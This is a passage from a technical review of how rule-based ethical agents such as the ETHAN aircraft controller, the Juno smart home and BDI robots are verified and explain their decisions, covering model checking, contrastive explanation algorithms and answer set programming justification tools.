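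GenEth can explain a choice by stating how the two actions compared on each feature and citing the part of the principle that decided between them. This suits the question "Why did you go in instead of waiting?", because the system made the decision by comparing those two options. The explanation gets longer when there are more options. The robot version chooses among six actions using eight features, so comparing the chosen action with the other five involves 40 differences. The explanation also doesn't justify the principle itself, so a patient who asks why three points of privacy are worth less than one point of safety would have to be referred to the ethicists' original cases.

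Some logic-based systems judge more than a single choice. Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier, working in the French ETHICAA project, used answer set programming to build a model that lets an agent judge its own behaviour and that of other agents. According to Dyoub and colleagues, the model allows several moral valuations but has no degrees of desire, capability or rightfulness. It could therefore classify two actions as wrong but not report that one was much worse. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues used a theorem prover to compare whole codes of ethics. Their example has two hospital patients, one on life support and one on expensive pain medication. The codes range from a harsh utilitarian one, under which the agents would end the first patient's life support and delay the second patient's drugs, to a benevolent one, under which they would do neither. If the automated reasoning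 fails, the agents are supposed to stop and ask a human.

### How ETHAN ranks its plans

Dennis and Fisher had ETHAN in mind when they called derivations "complex to follow". ETHAN is a BDI system that controls a simulated unmanned aircraft, and *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an early version. The aircraft normally uses plans written in advance, which the researchers assume are ethical because they comply with the Rules of the Air. ETHAN reasons about ethics only when no plan is available or the available ones have failed. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, each labelled with the ethical principles it risks violating.

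The agent ranks these plans by an ethical policy, an explicit ordering of principles by how serious it is to violate them in a given context. For the aircraft, a context is a phase of flight such as landing or lining up for take-off. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (Dennis, 2021) summarises how the agent compares two plans. The agent ignores the violations they share and finds the worst remaining violation in each plan. The plan with the more serious one is worse. If the two are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

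In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three options, with higher numbers marking more serious violations:

| Landing site | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

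The first field and the road both put critical infrastructure at risk and break the low-flying rule, so those violations cancel out. The field also puts objects on the ground and the aircraft at risk, while the road has no other violations, so the road is better. Between the road and the field with people, only the low-flying violation cancels out. That leaves a violation of rank 5 against one of rank 4, and the road is again better.

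This derivation is easy to follow and fits in a short answer: the aircraft chose the road over the field with power lines because landing in the field would also have endangered objects on the ground and the aircraft itself. The 2013 paper does not describe a component that would produce such an answer, although the agent's memory contains the labels and ranks needed for one.

ETHAN's reasoning is simple because it considers only whether a plan risks violating a principle, not how severe or likely the violation would be. It therefore treats a remote chance of hitting one person as worse than near-certain damage to critical infrastructure. A user could understand the explanation perfectly and still object that the aircraft had ignored how likely each outcome was.

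Explaining a decision can also require the aircraft's history. In a second scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. ETHAN requests new plans and turns left, which violates only the turn-right rule, but the intruder matches that move too. The two remaining plans are an emergency landing and a return to base. Both risk a collision with another aircraft, but the landing also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks a height rule, so the agent returns to base. The policy ranks this plan below turning left, so someone who asks "Why did you return to base?" needs to know that turning left had already failed.

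Even a very short policy can be misread. In the third scenario, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the most serious violation (4) and damage to the unmanned one as the least serious (1), and ETHAN turns left. But the paper's code listing numbers the four principles in the opposite order, which under the paper's own ranking rule would send the aircraft straight towards the manned one. This is presumably a slip in the listing, but each of the policy's four lines makes sense individually, and a reader has to work through an example to notice that the result is wrong.

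Dennis and colleagues based the scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. They hard-coded the planners for each scenario, and each planner returned three plans. They do not report asking either expert to follow the agent's reasoning.

### Proving that an agent follows its policy

Engineers can use model checking to gain confidence in ETHAN without reading its derivations one at a time. A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach and checks whether a stated property always holds. This is like testing every case, provided the model covers all the cases that matter.

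For the scenario with the intruder, Dennis and colleagues let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point. Each evasive plan could therefore succeed or fail, and the checker explored every order in which the agent might try them. They proved four properties, one for each ethical principle. The property for the most serious principle, φ₄ (do not collide with aircraft), is:

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

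The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the agent selects a plan that risks a collision with an aircraft, every untried plan carries the same risk. The properties for lesser principles require that when the agent selects a plan that violates one of them, every untried plan violates that principle or another at least as serious. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

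Dennis describes two other proofs. One used anonymous plans with every combination of violations, and the other kept the plans fixed but varied which were available. The second proof confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no empty field to land in. Mermet takes a similar approach in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, deriving the properties to prove from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules.

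A proof like this answers part of the worry about long derivations. An engineer who could never read every possible derivation can still know that none of them leads the agent to pick a worse plan when a better one is available. But the engineer has to understand the property, and others_violate has a definition of its own:

```
others_violate(L) if not untried_plan_not_violates(L)
untried_plan_not_violates(L) if untried_plan(P), not an_ethic_in(P,L)
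untried_plan(P) if applicable(P), not already_tried(P)
```

To understand the first line, a reader has to work through three nested default negations. That is less work than reading thousands of derivations, but an error here would affect the meaning of the whole proof.

The guarantee also depends on what the agent believes. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a crowded field as empty, the aircraft may land there without violating any property the researchers proved.

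### The smart home that would not evacuate

An agent can follow its policy perfectly even when the policy is wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give an example from their own work, in which they used a system called Juno to program a smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It judged actions by a version of the doctrine of double effect that also required the total value of an action's consequences to be positive.

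The model was small. Turning on the lights makes the lights be on. People can see if the lights are on or it is daytime. If the house calls for an evacuation and people can see, they leave, and if they leave they are safe. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lighting uses resources. If a fire breaks out at night, the house has four options:

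| Action | Result | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | People stay in danger | −1 |
| Call for evacuation | People cannot see to leave | 0 |
| Do both | People leave safely | 9 |

Only the last option has a positive total, and it is obviously the right one. But the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as a bad consequence, and it was the means by which people could see, leave and reach safety, so the house classified the evacuation as impermissible.

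Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this, and they admit that they had not fully understood the conditions of the doctrine they had programmed. They report only that the action breaks the condition about means. With the values printed in the paper, it also breaks the condition that no intended consequence may be negative, because the model gives the lights being on a negative value and lists it as an intended consequence. If an explanation gave only one of these reasons for the refusal, a programmer who fixed that problem would still have the other to fix.

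The designers of Juno could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a later consequence of the lights being on, rather than as a means of escape. They use the case to argue against relying on "sign off", in which the people affected by a system read its values and rules and approve them. Each line of the smart home's model looks sensible, and they think many people would have approved it.

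They recommend proving both that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, for example by always choosing the least bad option, and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios, such as always evacuating when there is a fire, by day or night. The smart home could pass the first check and fail the second. A scenario check could also reveal the error in the care robot's rule that counted every night-time refusal as informed. It would test whether the robot calls the nurse about every uninformed refusal of a vital drug, at any hour, with "uninformed" defined independently of the faulty rule.

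Scenario checks can reveal a bad policy, but only in situations that somebody thinks to specify. Some systems learn their users' values over time. For these, Dennis and Fisher suggest rechecking the learned rules against standard scenarios during use and raising an alert if the users' preferences lead to unacceptable results.

### A robot with an ethical black box

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put a BDI reasoner on a physical robot. Before the robot starts a task, an "ethical layer" simulates what would happen to the robot and to a nearby human. It measures how close each would come to danger, how close the robot would get to its objective, how far the robot would walk and how long it would wait. If every available task would bring the human too close to danger, the layer generates new ones.

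An earlier version of the system combined such measurements into a single score, which the researchers abandoned because it made decisions hard to understand and verify. The new version, a BDI program written in Python, compares tasks on one measurement at a time. The order follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. The researchers acknowledge the laws' shortcomings and use them only as a familiar test case.

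They tested the system with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot played the human. In one trial, the "human" walked towards object A, which was dangerous, while the ethical robot was supposed to walk to object B, which was safe. The layer considered five destinations: A, B and three points at which the robot could intercept the human. It reasoned as follows:

1. Going to A, B or the third interception point would let the human come within 1.5 metres of danger. The first two interception points would not, so they were better.
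2. The human had given no order, so obedience did not separate the two.
3. Both points would put the robot itself too close to danger, but the first was farther away from it, so the robot went there.

The human proxy stopped when the robot came within half a metre, and the robot then continued to B. This explanation is about as short as ETHAN's, but it depends on the 1.5-metre threshold. The layer treats two outcomes as equal if both are good enough by the relevant threshold. In another trial, the researchers lowered the danger thresholds to one metre and switched on extra rules for choosing an interception point. The first two points were then both safe enough for human and robot, and the robot picked the second because it allowed more time to wait. The thresholds are part of the ethical policy, even though they look like engineering settings, because they determine what counts as dangerous.

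The paper describes five trials, one for each experimental setting, and presents each as representative of several runs. The robots walked at about two and four centimetres per second, and the ethical layer updated its decision about once a second.

Bremner and colleagues also used model checking to prove that the decision module obeyed their version of Asimov's laws. With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, they stopped the checker after a week without a result. They got a result only by assuming that comparisons are consistent, so that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Without this assumption, the checker also covers impossible inputs in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the module then selects nothing. Even with the assumption, the model had about 1.7 million states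 and each proof of a law took between 64 and 77 hours.

The researchers consider three tasks sufficient because the layer generates three new ones when it needs them. In the trial just described, however, the module compared five tasks, the three new ones and the two originals. The printed formula for human safety also seems to have its two tasks in the wrong order. Under the paper's own definition, it requires that the chosen task never be the safer one for the human, while the English description beside it gives the sensible meaning. As with ETHAN's ranks, the slip is hard to see without working through the notation.

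The ethical layer keeps a log called an ethical black box, which Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed as a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. At every update, it records the positions of the robots and objects, the tasks considered, their measurements, the agent's beliefs, the rule it applied and the results of any comparisons. At one update a second, an hour of operation would produce about 3,600 records.

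Bremner and colleagues reconstructed the decision in each trial directly from these logs, which shows that the logs contain enough information for the robot's designers to recover its reasoning. They did not give the logs to an outside investigator or ask a user to work out from them why the robot had moved. However, they argue that such records should be open to outsiders, because companies whose partly autonomous vehicles carry data recorders have so far let only their own experts access the data.

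## How a BDI agent answers "Why did you do that?"

Bremner and colleagues read their robot's logs themselves to reconstruct its decisions. For BDI agents, software can do part of this work. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes an algorithm that takes an agent's program, a trace of what it did and a question, "Why did you do X?", and returns a list of reasons. Winikoff has since extended the algorithm to contrastive questions, "Why did you do X instead of F?", where F is called the foil.

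### A tree for getting coffee

Both versions use the agent's goal-plan tree, a diagram of its goals and plans. In the running example, an agent at a university wants coffee. The kitchen has a free machine that makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has a better machine in her office, and a shop sells very good but expensive coffee.

```
getCoffee (one)
    if staffCardAvailable: getKitchenCoffee (seq)
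        getStaffCard (one)
            if ownCard: getOwnCard
            if colleagueAvailable: getOthersCard
        goto(kitchen)
        getCoffee(kitchen)
    if AnnInOffice: getOfficeCoffee (seq)
        goto(office)
        getPod
        getCoffee(office)
    if haveMoney: getShopCoffee (seq)
        goto(shop)
        pay(shop)
        getCoffee(shop)
```

The word "if" introduces the condition under which an option is open to the agent. An action can also have preconditions, which must hold before the agent performs it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, the agent must have a card and be in the kitchen to get coffee there, and being in the kitchen is the postcondition of goto(kitchen).

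Each goal has one of five types:

| Type | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| all | Pursues every child, in any order |
| seq | Pursues every child, in the order given |
| one | Chooses any child whose condition holds |
| sone | Goes through the children in order and takes the first whose condition holds |
| xone | Takes the only child whose condition holds, since the conditions exclude one another |

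In the last three types, the agent pursues a single option, but each type calls for a different explanation. With "sone", the agent took an option because the conditions of the earlier ones failed. With "xone", the explanation only needs to state that the chosen option's condition held, because the others must then have been false. Only "one" lets the agent choose among available options by preference.

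### Six reasons for fetching a card

Suppose the agent got its own staff card, went to the kitchen and got coffee there. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was not in her office. Someone asks why the agent got its own card.

For desires, the algorithm collects every goal above the action in the tree, except goals that are a choice between options. "I wanted to get coffee" is less informative than "I wanted to get kitchen coffee", so the algorithm keeps only the more specific goal.

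The algorithm collects beliefs in three steps. First, it takes the preconditions of the action and of the agent's earlier actions, since the agent could not have reached this point without them. It drops any precondition that an earlier action brought about, so an agent explaining why it got coffee at the shop does not mention being at the shop, because it had just gone there. Next, the algorithm adds the conditions on the action and on the goals above it. Finally, for each choice above the action, it adds the failed conditions of the options that were unavailable to the agent.

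Valuings cover options that were open but not taken. For each of these, the algorithm reports that the agent preferred the option it chose.

Applied to the staff card, these rules produce six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| I wanted to get kitchen coffee | A goal above the action |
| I had my own card | The action's precondition, and also the condition on choosing it |
| A staff card was available | The condition on getKitchenCoffee |
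| Ann was not in her office | A closed option at getCoffee |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | An open option at getStaffCard |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | An open option at getCoffee |

A person asked the same question would probably say that the coffee machine needs a card, an answer that is not among the six. The algorithm leaves out the goal getStaffCard, which might have suggested this answer, because that goal is a choice. The original algorithm of Winikoff and colleagues also produced preparatory reasons, such as needing to pay to get coffee at the shop, and could report failed attempts. If Ann had left for a meeting by the time the agent reached her office, the agent could explain its trip to the shop by saying that it had tried and failed to get coffee from her. Winikoff's later definition contains only desires, beliefs and valuings.

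### From six reasons to two

The contrastive explanation leaves out reasons that do not bear on the difference between action X and the foil F, the action it is compared with. The full explanation uses every goal above X, a set written A(X). The contrastive one takes desires and conditions only from goals that are above X but not above F, written A(X) \ A(F). It takes reasons about choices from those goals and also from c, the lowest goal above both actions, because the paths to X and F separate there.

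Suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" The two actions sit side by side in the tree, so:

A(X) = A(F) = {getStaffCard, getKitchenCoffee, getCoffee}

A(X) \ A(F) = ∅ and c = getStaffCard

Four factors disappear:

- The filter on desires removes the wish for kitchen coffee, because that goal is above both actions.
- The filter on conditions removes the belief that a staff card was available, which is a condition on the same shared goal.
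- The filter on closed options removes Ann's absence. It mattered at getCoffee, which is above both actions but is not the lowest such goal.
- The filter on valuings removes the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee, which also belongs to the choice at getCoffee.

The agent is left with two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred its own card to a colleague's.

The contrastive version also drops the preconditions of the agent's earlier actions. This removes nothing here because getting the card was the agent's first action. Winikoff justifies the filter with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, arguing that someone who asks about X implies that X was the first thing to surprise them, so the agent need not explain the steps before it.

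How much a foil shortens the explanation depends heavily on which foil the question uses. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the goals above F are getShopCoffee and getCoffee. A(X) \ A(F) then contains getStaffCard and getKitchenCoffee, and c is getCoffee. All three goals above X count again, so the same rules return all six factors. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, don't explain why it chose the kitchen over the shop.

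People often leave the foil unstated. The algorithm then considers every valid foil, which is roughly every action that would have started a different option at some choice above X. It keeps a factor if the answer for any of these foils would include it. For the staff card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer for the shop alone includes all six factors, so a plain "Why?" gets the full explanation again.

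### A thousand random trees

To find out how much shorter contrastive explanations are in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees modelled on a published 22-node tree for a pancake-making robot. Each had at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five and up to five children per node. For every action in every tree, a program generated a trace containing that action and computed the full explanation, then a contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

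The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once full explanations exceeded about ten factors. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter than full ones for two example trees from a competition for agent programs, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics application.

The shape of the random trees partly explains this. Choices alternate with goals that require every child, so at a maximum depth of five, an action has at most two choices above it, each with at most four rejected options. This limits the length of the contrastive explanation, though deeper trees would raise the limit. The full explanation can keep growing because it includes the preconditions of earlier actions. The published code for generating trees also gives actions no postconditions, so no step brings about the precondition of a later one. In the coffee tree, the algorithm could drop several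 preconditions because earlier steps brought them about. The simulation therefore probably overstates how much shorter the contrastive explanation is for programs whose actions prepare for one another.

The simulation also did not involve people reading the explanations. Its conditions are arbitrary labels such as "P17", and it counts each as one factor, but in a real explanation one factor may be obvious and another may need a paragraph of background. It also gives every valid foil equal weight, although people are likely to ask about only a few. The filter did shorten the list, but a short list can still omit the reason the listener needed.

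### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) assume that the user has her own version of what happened, including what the agent perceived and which plans it has. They look for the point where her version and the agent's diverge, rather than trying to put everything relevant into one answer.

In one of their examples, a Mars rover should drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill there, but it stops at the waypoint. The user asks why it did not make the second move at time 17, and the rover asks why she thinks it should have. She names the plan she expected and its three conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the second location, and the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two but replies that the terrain had not been safe since time 15. When she asks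 why, it says that it perceived the change. They disagreed about one belief, and it took them twelve utterances to find it, even though the program had only four plans.

Any such dialogue must end, because the run has a beginning and each explanation goes further back in it, from an action to a plan chosen earlier, and from the plan to beliefs held earlier still. Dennis and Oren prove that if the two sides disagree about which action took place, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a root cause: something one side perceived, a plan the other side does not know about, or a different view of which plan has priority. The maximum number of utterances grows in proportion to g × T × k, where g is the number of conditions on a plan, T the number of time points and k the number of plans.

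The dialogue can also start from something the agent failed to do. Winikoff's algorithm explains actions in the trace, so it cannot explain why a robot simply stopped. This matters for ethical reasoners because many complaints about them would concern omissions, such as a care robot's failure to call the nurse.

Dennis and Oren assume, however, that both sides apply the rules of the agent's language correctly. Their user may lack a fact or a plan, but she never forgets a belief or draws the wrong conclusion from what she knows. This excludes the difficulty that Dennis and Fisher had conceded, where someone has all the facts but gets lost in the derivation. Dennis and Oren recognise the problem and leave fallible participants to future work. In their examples, a second software agent plays the human. A single dialogue may also reveal only one disagreement, and the user then has to correct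 her view and start again to find the next.

Davies and Esfandiari object in *Ex-Plan* that a user may have to ask a long chain of questions before reaching the decisive factor. Their system searches the trace for the user. It finds the plan behind the agent's action and the most similar plan that would have produced the foil, then picks out the conditions that only the foil plan has. For each of these, it looks for the last event that made the condition false. In one example, a household robot orders beer online instead of fetching one from the fridge. The foil plan requires beer in the fridge, and the trace shows when the robot stopped believing there was any. Winikoff's method would also report that the fridge had no beer, but not the event that changed the robot's belief.

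### Explaining only surprising actions

All of these methods give an explanation only when someone asks for one. Wang and colleagues want a household robot to explain itself unprompted, but only when its behaviour is likely to confuse the user. For example, a user might be confused if they ask the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher and it drives past the cups to the dishwasher.

Their first algorithm determines when the robot explains an action. For each action a, the robot stores a set N(a) of actions that the user would expect to follow it. If the next action is not in N(a), the robot explains that action and adds it to the set. If the sets start empty, the robot explains each pair of consecutive actions the first time it occurs. Designers can avoid this by entering familiar pairs in advance, such as opening a door and going through it, and they can keep separate sets for different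 users.

A second algorithm selects the content of the explanation. It gathers the context conditions of the current intention and of the intentions above it, then lists the robot's upcoming actions up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. In the dishwasher case, the explanation would be that the door is closed and the robot is on its way to open it. The printed formula collects conditions only from the intentions above the current one, which would probably leave out the closed door, but the accompanying text also includes the current intention's conditions.

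The test for surprise is easy to compute because it looks only at pairs of actions, but it ignores the reasons for them. Suppose the care robot has often logged a refusal and offered the dose again later. This pair of actions is now familiar, so the robot gives no explanation when it repeats them on the night the faulty rule counts Ann's refusal as informed. A serious ethical mistake can look like routine behaviour, and here the user would have to notice it and ask.

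### Foils that the user did not have in mind

Winikoff gives sample explanations from a search-and-rescue drone that has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation addresses why the drone flew to the station instead of charging its battery (the foil), so it gives only the reason that the drone was not yet at the station. A rescuer would more likely wonder why the drone had stopped guiding her, and the relevant reason would then be the low battery.

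A pancake robot has a similar problem. It explains that it is flipping a pancake with a spatula "because I have a spatula", which answers why it did not toss the pancake. Someone who wondered why it was flipping the pancake so soon needed to hear that the first side was done, but the filter had removed that reason. Winikoff suspects that mismatches like this help explain why people did not always prefer the contrastive version, and he suggests letting users state the foil themselves. But Davies and Esfandiari point out that users may not know which alternatives the agent had or what its program calls them.

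### Preferences that nobody recorded

The algorithm's valuings can be less informative than they seem. In the original coffee scenario, the researchers annotated each option by hand with its quality, cost and distance. The person who wants coffee cares most about quality, and the specification ranks the shop above the kitchen. An agent with those values and enough money would have gone to the shop. In Winikoff's later example, the agent has money but goes to the kitchen, and the explanation includes a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The algorithm infers this preference from the choice itself, because the agent chose the kitchen when both options were open.

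Without annotations, "I chose it because I preferred it" comes close to restating the question. It may also be unfaithful. If a designer labels a choice "one" but the agent simply takes the first applicable plan in its program, the agent will report a preference that played no part in the decision. With annotations, the agent can give a more useful answer, such as that it accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. But someone has to write the annotations and rank them by importance, which is much harder for privacy and patient safety than for coffee.

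Davies and Esfandiari's system has the same gap. It can report which condition blocked the foil, but when both plans were applicable, the choice depended on how the agent's software selects plans. The trace contains the reason for that choice only if the software records it.

### Reasons outside the plans

In another of Dennis and Oren's examples, a robot inspects a nuclear waste store. The user asks why it did not inspect the wall, and the dialogue ends by revealing that she prioritizes the wall while the robot prioritizes the barrels. The robot cannot explain why the barrels come first, because its program specifies the order of its plans but not the reason for it.

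In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of explanation. Developers need explanations in terms of the programming language, designers in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, and end users in terms of what the system is for. Their prototype generates the first two kinds from logs. The third needs information from outside the program, such as the requirements that developers agreed with future users, and they leave it to future work. In *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024) argue that developers should plan for explanation when they design an agent. At that stage, someone still remembers why the agent should do things in a particular order.

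Beliefs can also come from outside the plans. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it hit a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. Only by asking further questions does the investigator learn that the car's image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because packages hid part of the person's body. Winikoff proposes giving each component its own record and its own explainer, whose answers refer the user from one component to the next.

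In the care robot, the belief that matters most comes from rules. Its plan for calling the nurse has the condition must_notify(P), so the methods above would correctly attribute the call to the robot's belief that it had to notify the nurse about Ann, but they would leave out the ethical reasoning behind that belief. Searching the trace for the event that changed the belief might not help either. If a nurse enters told_risks(ann,d1), the duty to notify disappears, but the log may show only the new fact and no change to must_notify(ann). Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that their system can fail when conditions depend on rules, unless the agent's software also logs what the rules derive. An explanation of why the robot believed it had a duty therefore has to include the derivation.

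## How a logic program justifies a conclusion, and how long the justification becomes

Suppose Ann's daughter asks why the robot believed it had to notify the nurse. The answer is in the derivation of must_notify(ann). Researchers have built several tools that take a logic program and a conclusion and produce a justification, the part of the derivation that the tool shows the user as the reason for the conclusion. The tools differ most in how they handle "not".

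### Working backwards from a question

*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes s(CASP), a system that works backwards from a query such as must_notify(ann) until it reaches facts, much like the five-step derivation of the robot's duty. The system keeps a tree of everything it established on the way, which serves as the justification.

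To handle "not", s(CASP) first generates extra rules, called dual rules, for when a statement fails. A statement fails only if every rule for it fails, and a rule fails if at least one of its conditions does. In simplified form, the dual rules for informed refusal are:

```
not informed_refusal(P,D) if not competent(P)
not informed_refusal(P,D) if competent(P), not told_risks(P,D)
```

The system can print the tree in English, using stock phrases or messages that the programmer has written. In Ann's case the output would look roughly like this:

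```
the robot must notify the nurse about ann, because
    ann refuses d1, and
    missing d1 does serious harm, and
    there is no evidence that ann's refusal is informed, because
        ann is competent, and
        there is no evidence that anyone told ann the risks
```

"There is no evidence that" is the standard phrase for default negation, and "it is not the case that" is the one for strong negation. The first phrase therefore shows that the robot only lacks a record of the conversation.

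The tree includes Ann's competence, even though the robot would also have had to call the nurse if she were not competent. The two dual rules exclude each other so that s(CASP) finds one justification where it might otherwise find two, but this adds an unnecessary condition to the second rule. Arias and colleagues acknowledge this about a similar rule in a program that recommends eye treatments. The daughter might take "ann is competent" as a reason for the call, when competence counts against it.

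The rules for calling either the nurse or the daughter are circular, so the explanation is too. If someone asks why the robot calls the nurse, the answer would be that there is no evidence that it calls the daughter, because "it is assumed that" it calls the nurse. The stock phrase at least marks the assumption.

Arias and colleagues also tried s(CASP) on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of medical rules. The explanation for choosing an ACE inhibitor is 25 lines long. It includes the stage of the disease and a measurement of the patient's heart function, but eight lines begin with "there is no evidence that". Two of these concern pregnancy and a history of angioedema (a type of swelling), which a doctor would want to check before prescribing the drug.

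### Justifying an absence

In Ann's case, s(CASP) had to refute only one rule for informed refusal. If the home also counts written refusals as informed, the tree needs a second branch to show that Ann has not refused in writing. Thirty such rules would need thirty branches. Each branch has to show only one failed condition, but if two conditions fail in every rule, there are 2³⁰ possible justifications, over a billion, for the same conclusion. The dual rules avoid this by always using the first condition that fails.

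Variables make a justification longer. If the daughter asks why the robot has no duty to notify the nurse about her mother, the justification has to cover every dose, because a single uninformed refusal of a vital drug would create the duty.

Another tool, xclingo, leaves "not" conditions out of its explanations. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, give the example of a light that was off at the start and is still off twenty time steps later. A full account would have to list every combination of actions that could have turned the light on but did not happen. Xclingo lets programmers attach messages to rules and statements, in comments that an ordinary solver ignores. It runs a solver on a version of the program that records which rules applied, then builds trees from this record and prints the messages, skipping any step that has none.

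Leaving these out makes sense for a light, but less so for Ann. The explanation from xclingo would be that she refused the dose and that missing it does serious harm. It would leave out that there is no record of anyone telling her the risks, which is the one thing the daughter could do something about. When Arias and colleagues ran xclingo on the heart-failure program, its explanation for the ACE inhibitor likewise left out the contraindications the program had found no evidence for.

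The messages can also leave out information. For example, the managers' rule counts every refusal at night as informed. If the programmer writes messages for refuses and informed_refusal but not for night_time, the tool's explanation will be that Ann's refusal was informed because she refused. Nothing checks that a message's wording matches the rule, either. Cabalar and colleagues let programmers select steps for a good reason, since they expect a large explanation to be of little use to a human reader, but the programmer's selection limits what the reader can object to.

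*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023) presents xASP2, which also explains why a statement is absent from an answer set. It starts from a finished answer set and rebuilds it, first working out, without any guessing, which statements are false. In Ann's case, this is enough to recover must_notify(ann).

This process gets stuck on the two rules about whom to call. The tool then looks for the smallest set of statements it has to assume false to recover the rest of the answer set. Here it only has to assume that the robot does not call the daughter, from which it follows that the robot calls the nurse. The result is a graph that links each statement to those it depends on and marks the assumptions. There can be more than one minimal set of assumptions. *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications* (2021), which covers earlier work on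 the same approach, gives an example in which two such sets lead to different graphs for the same conclusion.

### Reasons reconstructed after solving

xclingo and xASP2 explain a conclusion by constructing a derivation after the solver has finished, rather than by logging the solver's search. Eiter and colleagues describe most explanation methods for answer set programming as post-hoc in this sense. Most answer set solvers replace the variables in a program with all their possible values and search for a consistent combination of true and false statements. Arias and colleagues point out that this search does not match how people perceive reasoning, so a log of it would make a poor explanation.

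Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, define the graphs that xclingo now uses. Each graph assigns every true statement one rule that derives it, and links the rule's positive conditions to the statement. No two statements may use the same rule, and the links may not form a cycle. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that every answer set has at least one such graph, and that their method generates all such graphs and no others. A justification built from one of these graphs correctly states how a conclusion follows from the rules, except that it leaves out the "not" conditions.

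However, a justification need not match the path the solver took, and there may be many possible justification graphs. Cabalar and Muñiz describe a row of firing squads. Each squad's captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and either shot is enough to make the next captain signal. With n squads, 3n + 1 statements are true but there are 2ⁿ explanations, because either rifleman can account for each later signal. Ten squads give 31 true statements and 1,024 explanations. A tool that prints one of these explanations might name a particular rifleman, although the prisoner would have died without his shot. A valid justification can therefore cite something that made no difference to the outcome.

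For an ethical reasoner, reconstruction matters most when a program has several answer sets. Every answer set contains must_notify(ann), so any valid derivation gives a good reason for the duty and is a faithful enough explanation for most purposes. But an explanation of the choice between nurse and daughter is not faithful enough, because the choice depends on which answer set the solver happens to return, and no justification built from the rules includes the reason for that.

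The trees from s(CASP) are more faithful because they record the system's own search. s(CASP) was also faster in the heart-failure test, taking 0.35 seconds against 1 minute 53 seconds for xclingo. The program had 1,024 answer sets because it left open treatments that were unrelated to the question. xclingo had to process all of them, while s(CASP) built only the part that concerned the drug.

### Questions and trade-offs that the tools miss

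Eiter and colleagues list eight questions that users may ask about an answer set program and compare these questions with the available methods. The examples below apply the questions to the care robot.

| Question | Example | Dedicated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this answer set contain or lack a statement? | Why must the robot notify the nurse? | Several, including xASP2 and, for true statements only, xclingo |
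| Why one statement instead of another? | Why ring the nurse instead of the daughter? | One |
| Why is this answer set the best? | Why is this the best order for the evening round? | None |
| Why does some answer set contain or lack a statement? | Why might the robot ring the daughter? | s(CASP) and why-not provenance, which finds changes to the program |
| Why does every answer set, or none, contain it? | Why does the robot always have to ring someone? | Formal proof systems |
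| Why is there no answer set? | Why do the rules contradict each other? | Several, mostly for programmers |
| Why do these particular answer sets contain it? | Why do three of the possible rounds start with Ann? | None |
| Why are there so many or so few answer sets? | Why are so few rounds possible? | None |

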